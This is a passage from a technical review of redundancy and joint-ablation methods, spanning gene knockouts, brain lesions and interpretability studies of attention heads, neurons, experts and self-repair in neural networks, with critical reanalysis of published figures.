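Suppose that every single mutant has fitness 0.8, every double mutant 0.5 and the triple mutant 0.2. Kuzmin and colleagues' formula predicts 0.176 for the triple mutant, so 0.2 is higher than expected. The ratio formula predicts 0.244, so 0.2 is lower than expected. The additive formula used for ablation predicts 0.1. The first two formulas always agree on the sign of a two-way interaction but can disagree on the sign of a three-way one. When Chitra and colleagues reanalysed 7,957 reported three-way interactions in yeast, 12% changed sign. Anyone who reports a three-way interaction between heads or neurons should say which formula they used.

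### Duplicated human genes

Genes are often copied during evolution, and the copies, called *paralogs*, may keep doing much the same job. Dede, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplex enCas12a screens detect functional buffering among paralogs*, suspected that this explained why many genes active in human cancer cells never seem essential when knocked out one at a time. Of 7,282 genes that are active in nearly all cancer cells, 3,032 had never proved essential in any single-gene knockout screen across hundreds of cell lines. These genes were more than twice as likely as commonly essential genes to have a close paralog.

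They used CRISPR, a method of cutting chosen genes, to knock out both members of about 400 gene pairs, nearly all of them paralogs, in lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer cells. They targeted each pair with 18 different combinations of guide molecules, which direct the cuts. To measure a single knockout, they paired the guide for that gene with one for a gene known to be nonessential, so that single and double knockouts used the same two-guide construct. After the cells had doubled ten times, they measured which constructs had become rarer. They calculated the expected double effect by adding the logarithms of the two single effects, which is equivalent to multiplying the fitness values.

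The screen found 24 synthetically lethal pairs that single knockouts had missed. Fourteen appeared in all three cell lines and 19 in at least two. One pair, CNOT7 and CNOT8, encodes alternative versions of the same part of a protein complex that regulates gene expression, so the cell can build the complex with either.

Four pairs in another complex, including two that earlier work had established as synthetically lethal, showed no interaction. Dede and colleagues think this is most likely because the three cell lines don't need that complex to survive. Removing two units together can reveal redundancy only if the measured behaviour requires the function they share. So ablating two redundant heads will have no effect on prompts that don't require what those heads do.

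Experimental error causes further misses. In a test on two surface proteins, the method knocked out both genes in only about 80% of cells. *Optimal methods for analyzing targeted pairwise knockout screens* concludes that even two good paralog screens can be expected to share only about half their hits. Missed redundancy can also hide drug targets. According to *Efficient gene knockout and genetic interaction screening*, single-gene screens failed to identify the MEK and ERK proteins as critical to cancer cells, because drugs against them work by inhibiting several paralogs at once.

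### One side of the brain or both

Most brain structures come in a left and a right copy, which neuroscientists can test as a pair. In the best-known case, the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, from a 27-year-old man with epilepsy in 1953. The man, known as H.M., kept his intelligence but could no longer form lasting memories of new events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described him and nine other patients in *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (1957). Removals on both sides impaired memory when they extended far enough back to damage the hippocampus. One patient who had lost most of the hippocampus on just one side had no lasting memory loss.

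Two-sided surgery removes more tissue, so greater memory loss after it wouldn't by itself indicate redundancy. The one-sided case is more informative, because that patient would have lost about half as much memory as H.M. if the two sides' contributions simply added together. However, the patients had different illnesses, and the operations also removed neighbouring structures.

Experiments on mice allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can silence a region briefly and then let it recover. Li and colleagues did this in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016). A mouse felt an object with its whiskers, waited through a short delay, and then licked left or right. During the delay, neurons in a premotor region called the anterior lateral motor cortex (ALM) carry the planned direction. Early in the delay, the experimenters silenced ALM by using light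 to activate inhibitory neurons, which shut down the cells around them. The activity that distinguished left from right returned before the mouse had to respond when they silenced one side, but not when they silenced both. After they cut the fibres that connect the hemispheres, each side could still hold a plan alone.

The two-sided condition is necessary because recovery after one-sided silencing could have another source. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models a cortical circuit, connected in a loop with the thalamus, that corrects errors in its activity that would affect the coming movement. The model predicts the same selective recovery after silencing, without a second hemisphere. In mice, the failure to recover after two-sided silencing points to the other hemisphere as the source.

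The redundancy isn't complete. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, a review, cites experiments in which silencing one side of ALM during the delay biased mice towards licking on the silenced side. Timing probably explains the difference, because a hemisphere silenced until the response has no time to recover.

### Computed ablations in a worm

Nobody has lesioned all pairs of neurons in any animal, but biologists have tested some combinations in the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019) cites an early experiment in which destroying both the AVA and AVD classes of neuron left the worm unable to move backwards, although destroying either class alone did not. In another, worms had to lose four classes of sensory neuron together before they entered a dormant larval stage regardless of their surroundings.

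Towlson and Barabási deleted neurons from the worm's wiring diagram on a computer, not in living worms, and calculated how many of the 95 body muscle cells signals from the touch neurons could still control independently. In the intact diagram, those signals can control 89. They tried all 38,781 pairs and all 3,580,779 triplets of 279 neurons, and predicted unexpected losses of control for 58 pairs and 46 triplets. In 57 of the pairs, deleting either neuron alone caused no loss. In the remaining pair, deleting the second neuron enlarged the loss caused by deleting the first.

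Six neurons provide the only connections to one group of four muscle cells, and controlling four muscles independently requires at least four independent signals. The worm can therefore lose any two of the six neurons and still control the four muscles independently, but it cannot lose three. Every set of three is a minimal cut set, which accounts for 20 of the 46 triplets.

These figures are predictions about a diagram, and the predicted effects are small. Ablating a synthetic pair would remove the worm's independent control of only one muscle cell. A real worm might show no visible change in movement, or might lose abilities that the calculation ignores. The study is therefore more useful for choosing lesions to try than as evidence of how much redundancy the animal has.

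### Slow compensation

Organisms can also adapt after losing a gene or brain tissue. A yeast colony grows for many generations before anyone measures it, and a patient's brain has months to adjust after surgery. If deleting one gene does no damage, a second gene may have been sufficient all along, or the cell may have made more of the second gene's product after the first was deleted.

Biologists can look for such a change by measuring the suspected backup. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* examined tumours that had lost one copy of a gene and found cases where a paralog compensated at the protein level. Such compensation was more common among gene pairs already known to be synthetically lethal. In yeast, *Systematic triple-mutant analysis uncovers functional connectivity between pathways involved in chromosome regulation* found that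 the protein Rdh54 binds more strongly to chromosomes when two other proteins, Asf1 and Cac1, are both missing, and compensates for their absence.

A trained network with frozen weights can't adapt in this way. Self-repair in language models relies on computations fixed during training, and for a single prediction it happens within one forward pass. When the model generates longer text, the ablation can also change the words that become its later input, so experimenters who want to exclude this effect compare predictions on a fixed text.

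Ablation in a network is also reversible. One can run the same model on the same prompt with A off, B off and both off, whereas a geneticist needs separate strains and a surgeon needs separate patients. Briefly silencing brain regions in mice comes closer, since the same animal can be tested in every condition, though it may learn between trials. Networks lose this advantage if engineers retrain them after removing a part, because the weights can change to make up for the loss. Good performance after retraining therefore doesn't show that a backup existed before the removal.

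## Removing pairs and groups in neural networks

An experimenter can remove pairs or groups of units from a trained network, much as the yeast geneticists did with genes in double and triple mutants. The most complete version of this experiment is a *factorial design*, which tests every on/off combination of the chosen units.

### The factorial design

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a group of n units, a set of prompts, a performance measure and an ablation method.
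2. Run the prompts with every on/off combination. Two units need 4 runs, three need 8 and six need 64.
3. Subtract each combination's performance from that of the intact model to get its damage.
4. Starting with pairs, subtract from each joint damage everything that the smaller sets inside it already explain. What remains is the interaction of that set.

For a pair this is the interaction in the four-cell table, and for three units it equals the Möbius formula.

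The table also includes the sign rule for pairs. Removing two units together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone when the units cover for each other, and less when one depends on the other.

This rule doesn't carry over to the three-way term. Three interchangeable units have a three-way interaction of +1, but so do three units in series. Removing one, two or all three units of the series does damage of 1, so the Möbius formula gives 1 − 3 + 3 = +1. For larger groups it is therefore safer to subtract the sum of the single damages from the joint damage, which gives +1 for the interchangeable units and −2 for the series.

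The rule also assumes that we measure damage from the intact model. Suppose we instead start with both members of a redundant pair switched off and measure what each one restores. Either restores the whole behaviour, so the separate gains add up to 2, but the joint gain is only 1. The same pair is therefore "superadditive" when we measure damage and "subadditive" when we measure restoration, and this reversal has caused at least one serious misreading.

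A factorial design tests every combination of removals only within the chosen group. If a third unit outside the group can serve the same function as a redundant pair, performance is the same in all four conditions and the pair appears unused. The number of runs doubles with each added unit, so most researchers have instead removed selected pairs or progressively larger sets.

### Selective units in image classifiers

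Researchers who study image classifiers have often focused on units that respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They gave each unit a *class selectivity* score, from 0 for equal average activity on every class to 1 for activity on one class only. Then they set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose.

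In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance and might even harm performance.

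Removing single units provides only weak support for that conclusion, because other selective units may compensate for the one removed. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the single-unit result in 2018, but selectivity appeared mildly beneficial when they removed many units cumulatively. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites their work in warning that redundancy across units can make single ablations misleading.

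Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, also removed units in groups. In four image classifiers, they sorted each layer's units into sixteen equal groups by selectivity and average activation, then ablated one group at a time. Ablating the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. For pictures of bookcases, removing one such group pushed the right answer down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking. They suggest that earlier studies missed this pattern because they ignored activation or mixed units from different layers.

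These results don't establish redundancy, however. Removing a hundred units should do more damage than removing one, even if each unit contributes independently and the effects add up. Hayne and colleagues don't compare the damage from removing a group with the sum of the damages from removing each member separately, so they can't tell whether the units cover for one another. They also found groups whose removal had no effect, even though a simple classifier could accurately read the class from them. The network may not use those units to identify the class, or units outside the group may carry the same information.

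Morcos and colleagues came closer to testing for redundancy when they studied *dropout*, a training method that switches off a random fraction of units at each step. They reasoned that a network could protect memorised information by copying it into several units, but that training would encourage only as many copies as the dropout fraction required. They trained digit classifiers with 10%, 20% or 30% dropout, some on correct labels and some on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Then they removed units in random order. Both kinds of network lost little accuracy until the fraction of units removed exceeded the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster.

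That pattern is consistent with copies, although the experiment doesn't locate any. Random removal is also a poor way to find them, because it rarely removes every copy. If a network holds three copies of something and we remove a random fraction f of its units, we remove all three with a probability of about f³. That is 0.8% when we remove a fifth of the units and 12.5% when we remove half. By then the network has lost much else, and we can't tell from the curve which units were copies of each other.

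The replacement value also affects the results when groups of units are removed. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, the reverse of the usual result in the transformers described earlier. Experimenters therefore can't assume that mean ablation does less damage when they remove many units at once.

### Attention heads, singly and together

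Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from two transformers, BERT and an English-to-French translation model, by setting the heads' outputs to zero. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The intact translation model scored 36.05.

The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. Only eight of these 96 heads changed the score significantly when removed alone, and removing four of those eight *improved* it. Michel and colleagues call a head "redundant given the rest of the model" if removing it makes little difference. This description fits both heads that do nothing and heads whose function other parts of the model can perform.

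They then removed all but one head from a layer, keeping each head in turn and reporting the best result. In BERT, this caused no significant loss in any layer. In the translation model, most layers also worked well with one head, but reducing the last layer connecting the encoder to the decoder, which writes the French sentence, lowered the score by at least 13.56 points.

Their published figures can be used to check whether the losses from removing heads separately add up to the loss from removing them together, though they don't make this comparison. In the first encoder layer, removing all heads but the best one lowered the score by 1.31 points. Removing each of the 16 heads separately changed the score by between −0.53 and +0.11. Whichever head is kept, the separate losses of the other 15 add up to at most 0.51 points. The joint loss therefore exceeds the sum by at least 0.80 points,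 which suggests that some of these heads compensate for one another. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each result contains sampling error, and adding 15 results also adds their errors.

In the fifth encoder layer, by contrast, the model translated as well with one head as with all sixteen. The other 15 may do nothing useful for translation, or heads in other layers may compensate when they are removed. Removing most heads from one layer can't distinguish these explanations, because the other layers stay intact.

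Michel and colleagues also removed heads from the whole model, 10% at a time, starting with those to which the loss was least sensitive, as estimated by a derivative. They could remove about 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeably hurting performance, but removing more made it drop sharply. Ranking the heads by the measured damage from removing each one alone gave worse results than ranking them by the derivative, so even exact measurements of individual damage were a poor guide to which heads could be removed together.

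Most heads seem dispensable when removed one at a time, but the joint removals show that the majority have to stay. Redundancy could explain this, but so could small additive losses. If removing each of 80 heads lowered the score by half a point, removing them all would lower it by 40. The sharp drop seems to favour redundancy, but the order of removal also contributes to it, since the heads with the largest estimated effects are removed last. Comparing the joint loss with the sum of the single losses for each set of removed heads would distinguish the two explanations, as it does in the first encoder layer.

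### Pairs of units in a digit classifier

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a very small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. They removed the 20 units one at a time and in pairs, and looked for pairs whose joint effect was larger than the sum of the two single effects.

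The effects of removing a single unit varied widely. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, unit 19 by 11.6 and unit 6 by only 1.4. Four of the 20 units had similarly small effects, and Meyes and colleagues suggested them as the best candidates for pruning.

The pairwise test measured how many images the network misclassified only when both units were missing. Units 4 and 16 had the largest excess over the sum of their separate effects. Removing units 12 and 19 together made the network misclassify more than half of the sixes that it still recognised after either was removed alone. Removing either of these units alone does visible damage, so a study of single removals would have kept both, but it would have missed that each compensated for the loss of the other on sixes.

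Counting images this way is less strict than measuring an interaction in the logits, because even when the effects of removing two units simply add, an image can cross the decision boundary only when both are removed. The test is therefore better evidence that the classifier's answers stay the same when either unit is removed alone than that the units interact inside the network.

Meyes and colleagues also report a pair with the opposite effect. Removing unit 5 alone improved the recognition of fives by 3.14 points, removing unit 10 alone improved it by 0.45, and removing both improved it by 5.16. Improvement is negative damage, so the interaction for this class is −5.16 + 3.59 = −1.57 points. The two units are in the same layer, so neither can feed the other, although the sign rule would suggest serial dependence. Both units seem to have made the network worse at recognising fives, with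 each still doing some harm when the other was gone. The sign rule is therefore reliable only for units that help the behaviour.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed factorial experiment on a language model so far in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly work together. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the prediction from its activation and a derivative, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that often appeared together and split the graph into clusters.

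One cluster contains six neurons, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After the article "an", they favour words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues removed all six from the otherwise intact model and ran it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". The median KL divergence from the intact model's prediction was 4.99, a very large change. Removing six random neurons barely changed the prediction.

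To see how the six neurons work together, they ran all 64 on/off combinations on 100 prompts. The model was already damaged, because they had set all the other MLP neurons in those six layers to zero except four that are influential on a wide range of prompts. The table gives the mean KL divergence they measured. Its last column comes from a simple additive calculation explained below.

| Neurons removed, by layer | Measured KL | Additive calculation |
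|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06–0.07 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| All except 14 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| All except 14 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All except 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 0.18 |
| All six | 4.56 | 4.57 |

With all six neurons on, the KL divergence is already 0.06. Removing either the layer-14 or the layer-5 neuron raises it by at most 0.01, while removing both raises it by 0.59. The interaction is therefore between 0.57 and 0.59, so nearly all of the damage appears only when both are missing. A study that removed one neuron at a time would have found nothing, even though the layer-14 neuron can restore most of the behaviour without the other five.

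No other pair does more damage than this one, so the three pairwise interactions among the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 can add up to at most about 1.8. Removing all three neurons does damage of 2.14, so at least 0.3 comes from a three-way interaction. A serial chain can't explain this interaction, because the damage from removing each neuron alone is close to zero.

Shilov and colleagues describe the group as a form of "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal and partly substitutable contributions. In 2024 Mueller could cite no confirmed case of overdetermination in a large language model, and this group comes close to being one. The strongest evidence comes from removing the layer-14 neuron, which can't change the activity of the other five within the same forward pass because they are all in earlier layers. Their existing activity was together enough to keep the KL divergence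 at 0.06 to 0.07, so no backup within the group had to switch on, although units in later layers may have helped to compensate. This argument doesn't work for the earlier neurons, because removing one of them could change the activity of a later member of the group.

KL divergence can make additive contributions look redundant, so apparent redundancy doesn't establish that the neurons interact inside the network. Suppose that each neuron adds a fixed amount to m, the log-odds of a word that begins with a vowel against one that doesn't. If the intact model almost always chooses a word that begins with a vowel, and the relative probabilities of those words don't change, the KL divergence is about ln(1 + e^(−m)), plus the 0.06 already present. Let m start at 9.1, and let the neurons in layers 14, 5 and 12 contribute 4.5, 4.4 and 2.2, with 2.5 from the other three together. These values produce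 the last column of the table.

The fit is close, although the values were chosen to match the measurements and the real figures are averages over 100 prompts. It shows that the neurons could be additive in the logits and still redundant for the prediction. With a margin of 9.1, the model can lose one large contribution and still assign almost all of the probability to a vowel. This is the same mechanism as in the earlier example of two neurons that push a third onto a plateau. It also fits Mueller's view that most joint causes in networks are additive. If the neurons in layers 14 and 5 are additive in the logits, their interaction would be about 0.6 in KL divergence and 0 in log-odds, so anyone who claims overdetermination here has to specify the measure.

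The experiment's starting point also limits the claim, because Shilov and colleagues had already switched off other neurons. They don't report single or pairwise removals in the intact model, where those neurons might provide more backups or work against the group. Their test on the 8,000 prompts hints that some do work against it. Removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the six layers gave a median KL divergence of 3.15, less than the 4.99 from removing the six neurons alone. Some of the other neurons probably push towards the wrong kind of word once the six are gone.

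The other limitation is the choice of prompts. Shilov and colleagues drew the 100 prompts from those where the group had already proved necessary (removing it substantially changed the prediction) and sufficient (keeping it while removing the other neurons preserved the prediction). This selection makes it likely that removing all six neurons does great damage, but it doesn't make single removals harmless. Although the redundancy is therefore a real finding about these prompts, its frequency on ordinary text is unknown.

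Not every group in this model is redundant. Seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 help the model copy a name, such as a file name, from earlier in the prompt. Removing just one of them, in layer 23, raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. We can therefore find this neuron by single removal, and the other six can't replace it. They may well depend on it, but we can't establish that from the single removal alone.

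### Removing experts one after another

A *mixture-of-experts* model splits the MLP part of each layer into many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. This makes experts natural units for joint removal. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) studied OLMoE, an open language model with 16 layers and 64 experts per layer. The router selects eight experts in each layer for each token.

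They removed the active experts in one layer at one token position, starting with the one the router weighted most heavily. They tested six layers, with 500 positions for each number of removals. The table gives the mean rise in loss, in nats, for three of these layers. A rise of 0.083 nats is equivalent to the probability of the actual next token falling by about 8%, and a rise of 0.431 nats to it falling by about 35%.

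| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts barely affected the model. Engmann and colleagues call this a redundancy buffer. In their tests, usage statistics didn't predict the effect of removing a single expert, yet engineers successfully use those statistics to choose which experts to prune. They explain this success by the buffer, since a bad criterion works as well as a good one if almost any choice of expert is harmless.

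But they never removed the eighth expert. If removing it raised the loss sharply, the last expert had been supporting the behaviour, and the eight would be redundant. If removing all eight still raised the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat, the experts in that layer would matter little at that position, since the residual stream carries the token's vector forward even when a layer adds nothing to it, and 15 other layers continue to work. The explanation of pruning holds in either case because it requires only that the removals be harmless, but calling the experts redundant requires measuring the loss with all eight removed.

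Layer 15, the last one, behaves differently. Engmann and colleagues write that it breaks when they remove a second expert, but the figures don't show a break. The first removal does 0.082 nats of damage, the second adds 0.073, and the seventh adds only 0.028. If the experts compensated for one another, we would expect later removals to do more damage. But the experts were removed in descending order of initial weight, which makes such an increase harder to detect. A proper test would measure the damage from removing each of the seven experts alone and compare the sum with the 0.431 nats from removing them all together.

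The effect also varies widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. After seven removals, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including the last. But in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at 5% of positions, so the probability of the next token fell to less than a thirteenth of its original value. The experts may therefore be unnecessary for most tokens but vital for a few, and an average interaction could miss redundancy that exists only for those few.

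### Joint-to-summed ratios in Geneformer

Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million single cells, with genes in place of words. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed learned features from it in groups of three. Each of his eight triplets contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11 associated with the same or related biological processes. He ran all eight on/off combinations of each triplet on 200 cells and recorded how features in layer 17 changed.

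He measured each change with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and calculated the ratio

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

Kendiukhov found an average ratio of 0.59 for triplets of features from the same process. In an earlier study, he had found a median of 0.74 for pairs. He interprets a ratio below 1 as redundancy, and the drop from 0.74 to 0.59 as evidence that redundancy deepens as more features are involved.

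By the sign rule, Kendiukhov's classification is backwards. He classifies ratios above 1 as *synergy* and reports almost none, but he measures changes from the intact model, where redundant units have small separate effects and a large joint one. A perfectly redundant pair would have separate effects of 0 and a joint effect above 0, so its ratio would be infinite. A partly redundant pair with separate effects of 0.2 each and a joint effect of 1 would have a ratio of 1/(0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5. His classification would be right if he had started with the features disabled and measured what each one restored.

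Several other arrangements produce ratios below 1:

- *Serial dependence.* If feature A acts on the target only through feature B, removing either one has an effect of 1 and removing both also has an effect of 1. The ratio is 0.5. Since the three features come from successive layers, the earlier ones can easily feed the later ones.
- *One signal counted several times.* A signal that enters the residual stream at layer 0 may still be there at layers 5 and 11, where Kendiukhov's separately trained dictionaries of features would list it again. Removing it at any of the three places has much the same effect, so the ratio falls towards a third.
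- *Effects in opposite directions.* If one removal raises the target by 1 and the other lowers it by 0.5, simple addition gives a joint change of 0.5. The ratio is 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33, because the formula discards the signs before adding.
- *A changing standard deviation.* Suppose two removals each shift the average by 1 and together shift it by 2. If the standard deviation is 1 after a single removal and 1.35 after both, the joint d is 1.48 and the ratio is 0.74, although the shifts are perfectly additive.

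The second case may be close to what Kendiukhov means, since he writes that features carry redundant copies of information. Three features can contain the same information even if none of them has an effect when another is missing. A message passed along a chain of three people exists in three copies, but it won't arrive if any of the people is absent.

His evidence on the third feature supports the same conclusion. After two features are removed, removing the third causes little further change, with medians between 0.006 and 0.184. If the units were interchangeable, the last removal should do the most damage, because it eliminates the last working path. We would expect a small final effect if the earlier removals had already cut the path.

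The claim that redundancy deepens also fails by its own measure. The pairs inside his same-process triplets have an average ratio of 0.75. If each individual effect is 1 and all effects have the same direction, a pair has a joint effect of 1.5, which is an interaction of −0.5. A triplet with only three such pairwise interactions would have a joint effect of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and a ratio of 0.50. The measured triplet ratio is higher, at 0.59, so the ratio falls less from pairs to triplets than it would with pairwise interactions alone.

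The study also does not compare its triplets with unrelated features. The one triplet that mixes two processes, DNA repair and cell division, has a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for features from a single process. If the ratio measured how much features of one process substitute for each other, we would expect the mixed triplet's ratio to be closer to 1, though a single triplet is weak evidence.

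Kendiukhov measured overlap between the effects of removing these features, which may be useful to know. To look for redundancy with the same tools, he could choose features from a single layer, which can't feed into one another, keep the signs of their effects, and look for joint changes larger than the sum of the individual changes. In his data, 4,703 of 5,000 effects on layer-17 features were below the sum, 290 were about equal to it, and only seven were above it. Those seven are the only possible evidence of features that compensate for one another, and four come from the mixed triplet.

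## Removing one unit and measuring the others

Joint removal tests only the pairs and groups that an experimenter has chosen. Another design starts from one known unit, A. The experimenter runs a prompt through the intact model, runs it again with A ablated, and compares every other unit's direct contribution to the output between the two runs. These two forward passes cover all the candidates, and any unit that contributes more when A is missing may be a backup.

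### Direct and total effects

Because the residual stream is a sum, each unit's output contributes a definite part of the final logits, provided that we hold one normalisation step constant. This part is the unit's *direct effect*. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the change in the logits when we change one unit and hold every other unit at its value from the intact run. An ordinary ablation measures the *total effect*, which is the change in the logits when later units are free to respond.

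Suppose that three units and the rest of the network contribute to a logit difference as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Intact model | A ablated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| C | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.4 |

Ablating A removes a direct contribution of 2.0, but the logit difference falls by only 0.6. Later units make up the other 1.4, or 70% of the loss. B supplies 0.8 of this by doing part of what A did. C supplies 0.6 by lowering the logit difference less than it did before. The 1.4 includes both changes, but only B is redundant with A, because C does not support the behaviour when A is missing.

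This subtraction suits units that write a lot directly to the output. An early head that only passes information to later heads has a direct effect near zero but a large total effect, so the difference between the two measures how much removing the head disrupts later computation. McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in the early layers of their model.

### The backup name movers

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) first reported this kind of compensation while studying a grammatical task, *indirect object identification*, in GPT-2 small. In this task, illustrated earlier with Mary and John, the model has to predict the name that has appeared only once. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, and it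 was higher in 99.3% of them.

In their account, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the name movers copy the remaining name into the output. They identified the name movers by *path patching*. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that pass through no other attention head. This approximates the head's direct effect, although MLP layers can still respond to the change. Patching three heads sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching two others raised it, because these *negative name movers* reduce the logit of the name they attend to.

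Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any copies. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5% (Gong and colleagues report 11%, from a set-up with a lower intact value of 2.57). Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found new heads with strong direct effects, the eight strongest of which they called *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one copied the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses, so at least some of them were not spare copies.

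This procedure ranks heads by their direct effect after the removal, not by how much that effect has grown, so a head with a steady, moderate effect could enter the list only because the stronger heads are gone. But Gong and colleagues later recovered the same eight heads, with a score of 0.94 out of 1, when they ablated the name movers and ranked the other heads by the growth in their direct effect.

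### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backups by training the network to work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one whole layer at a time, using outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the model's top answer relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

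In most layers the direct effect was larger than the total effect, so later layers were compensating for the ablation. On one prompt, for example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the same answer. *The Hydra Effect* names this compensation after the monster that grows new heads. The paper also reports that late MLP layers tend to push down the model's top answer, which it calls *erasure*, and that these layers pushed less when an attention layer promoting that answer was ablated.

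Their figure of about 70% recovery combines the two responses. After ablations in the earlier layers, changes in attention made up more of the response. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. The response was also most regular at layer 23, where the lost direct effect explained 92% of its variance. The clearest example of self-repair in this model is therefore mostly a case of C in the table, not B.

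McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference between an eraser and a backup with two toy models. In both, the output is x plus a second term that depends on x, and x is normally u. In the eraser model, the second term is −x, which always cancels x, so the output is always 0. In the backup model, the second term is 0 when x is present and u when x is set to 0, so it replaces x and the output is always u. Setting x to 0 changes neither output, so x has a total effect of zero in both models.

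Their results show that self-repair can arise without dropout. They say this disproves the dropout explanation, but dropout may still have caused some of the backups in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make robustness useful.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Factual prompts and whole-layer ablations might be special cases, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, resample-ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text in Pythia and GPT-2 models and Llama-7B. They examined the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Self-repair appeared in the later layers of every model, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For the same ablated head, later units might restore almost nothing on one token and more than was lost on another.

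Some of this repair involved no other unit. In Pythia models, each layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so nothing but the final normalisation step comes after a head in the last layer. Such heads still lost less in total than directly. The final step divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and magnifies everything that remains. For a last-layer head, Rushing and Nanda derive

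change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the lost effect. In a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, the scale shifted in this direction on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation, and all of them under zero ablation.

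Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. Their summary instead describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. This rescaling by normalisation isn't redundancy, because no other unit supplies what the head contributed. It can also distort the results of experiments that remove several units together.

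They also traced erasure to individual neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

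Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. They suggested that, besides normalisation and erasure, each layer may reduce whatever error remains in a provisional answer held in the residual stream. Several heads could then be capable of the same task, and a later one would act only if an earlier one had not. That would be real preemption, but they presented the idea as speculative.

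### Ablation by degrees

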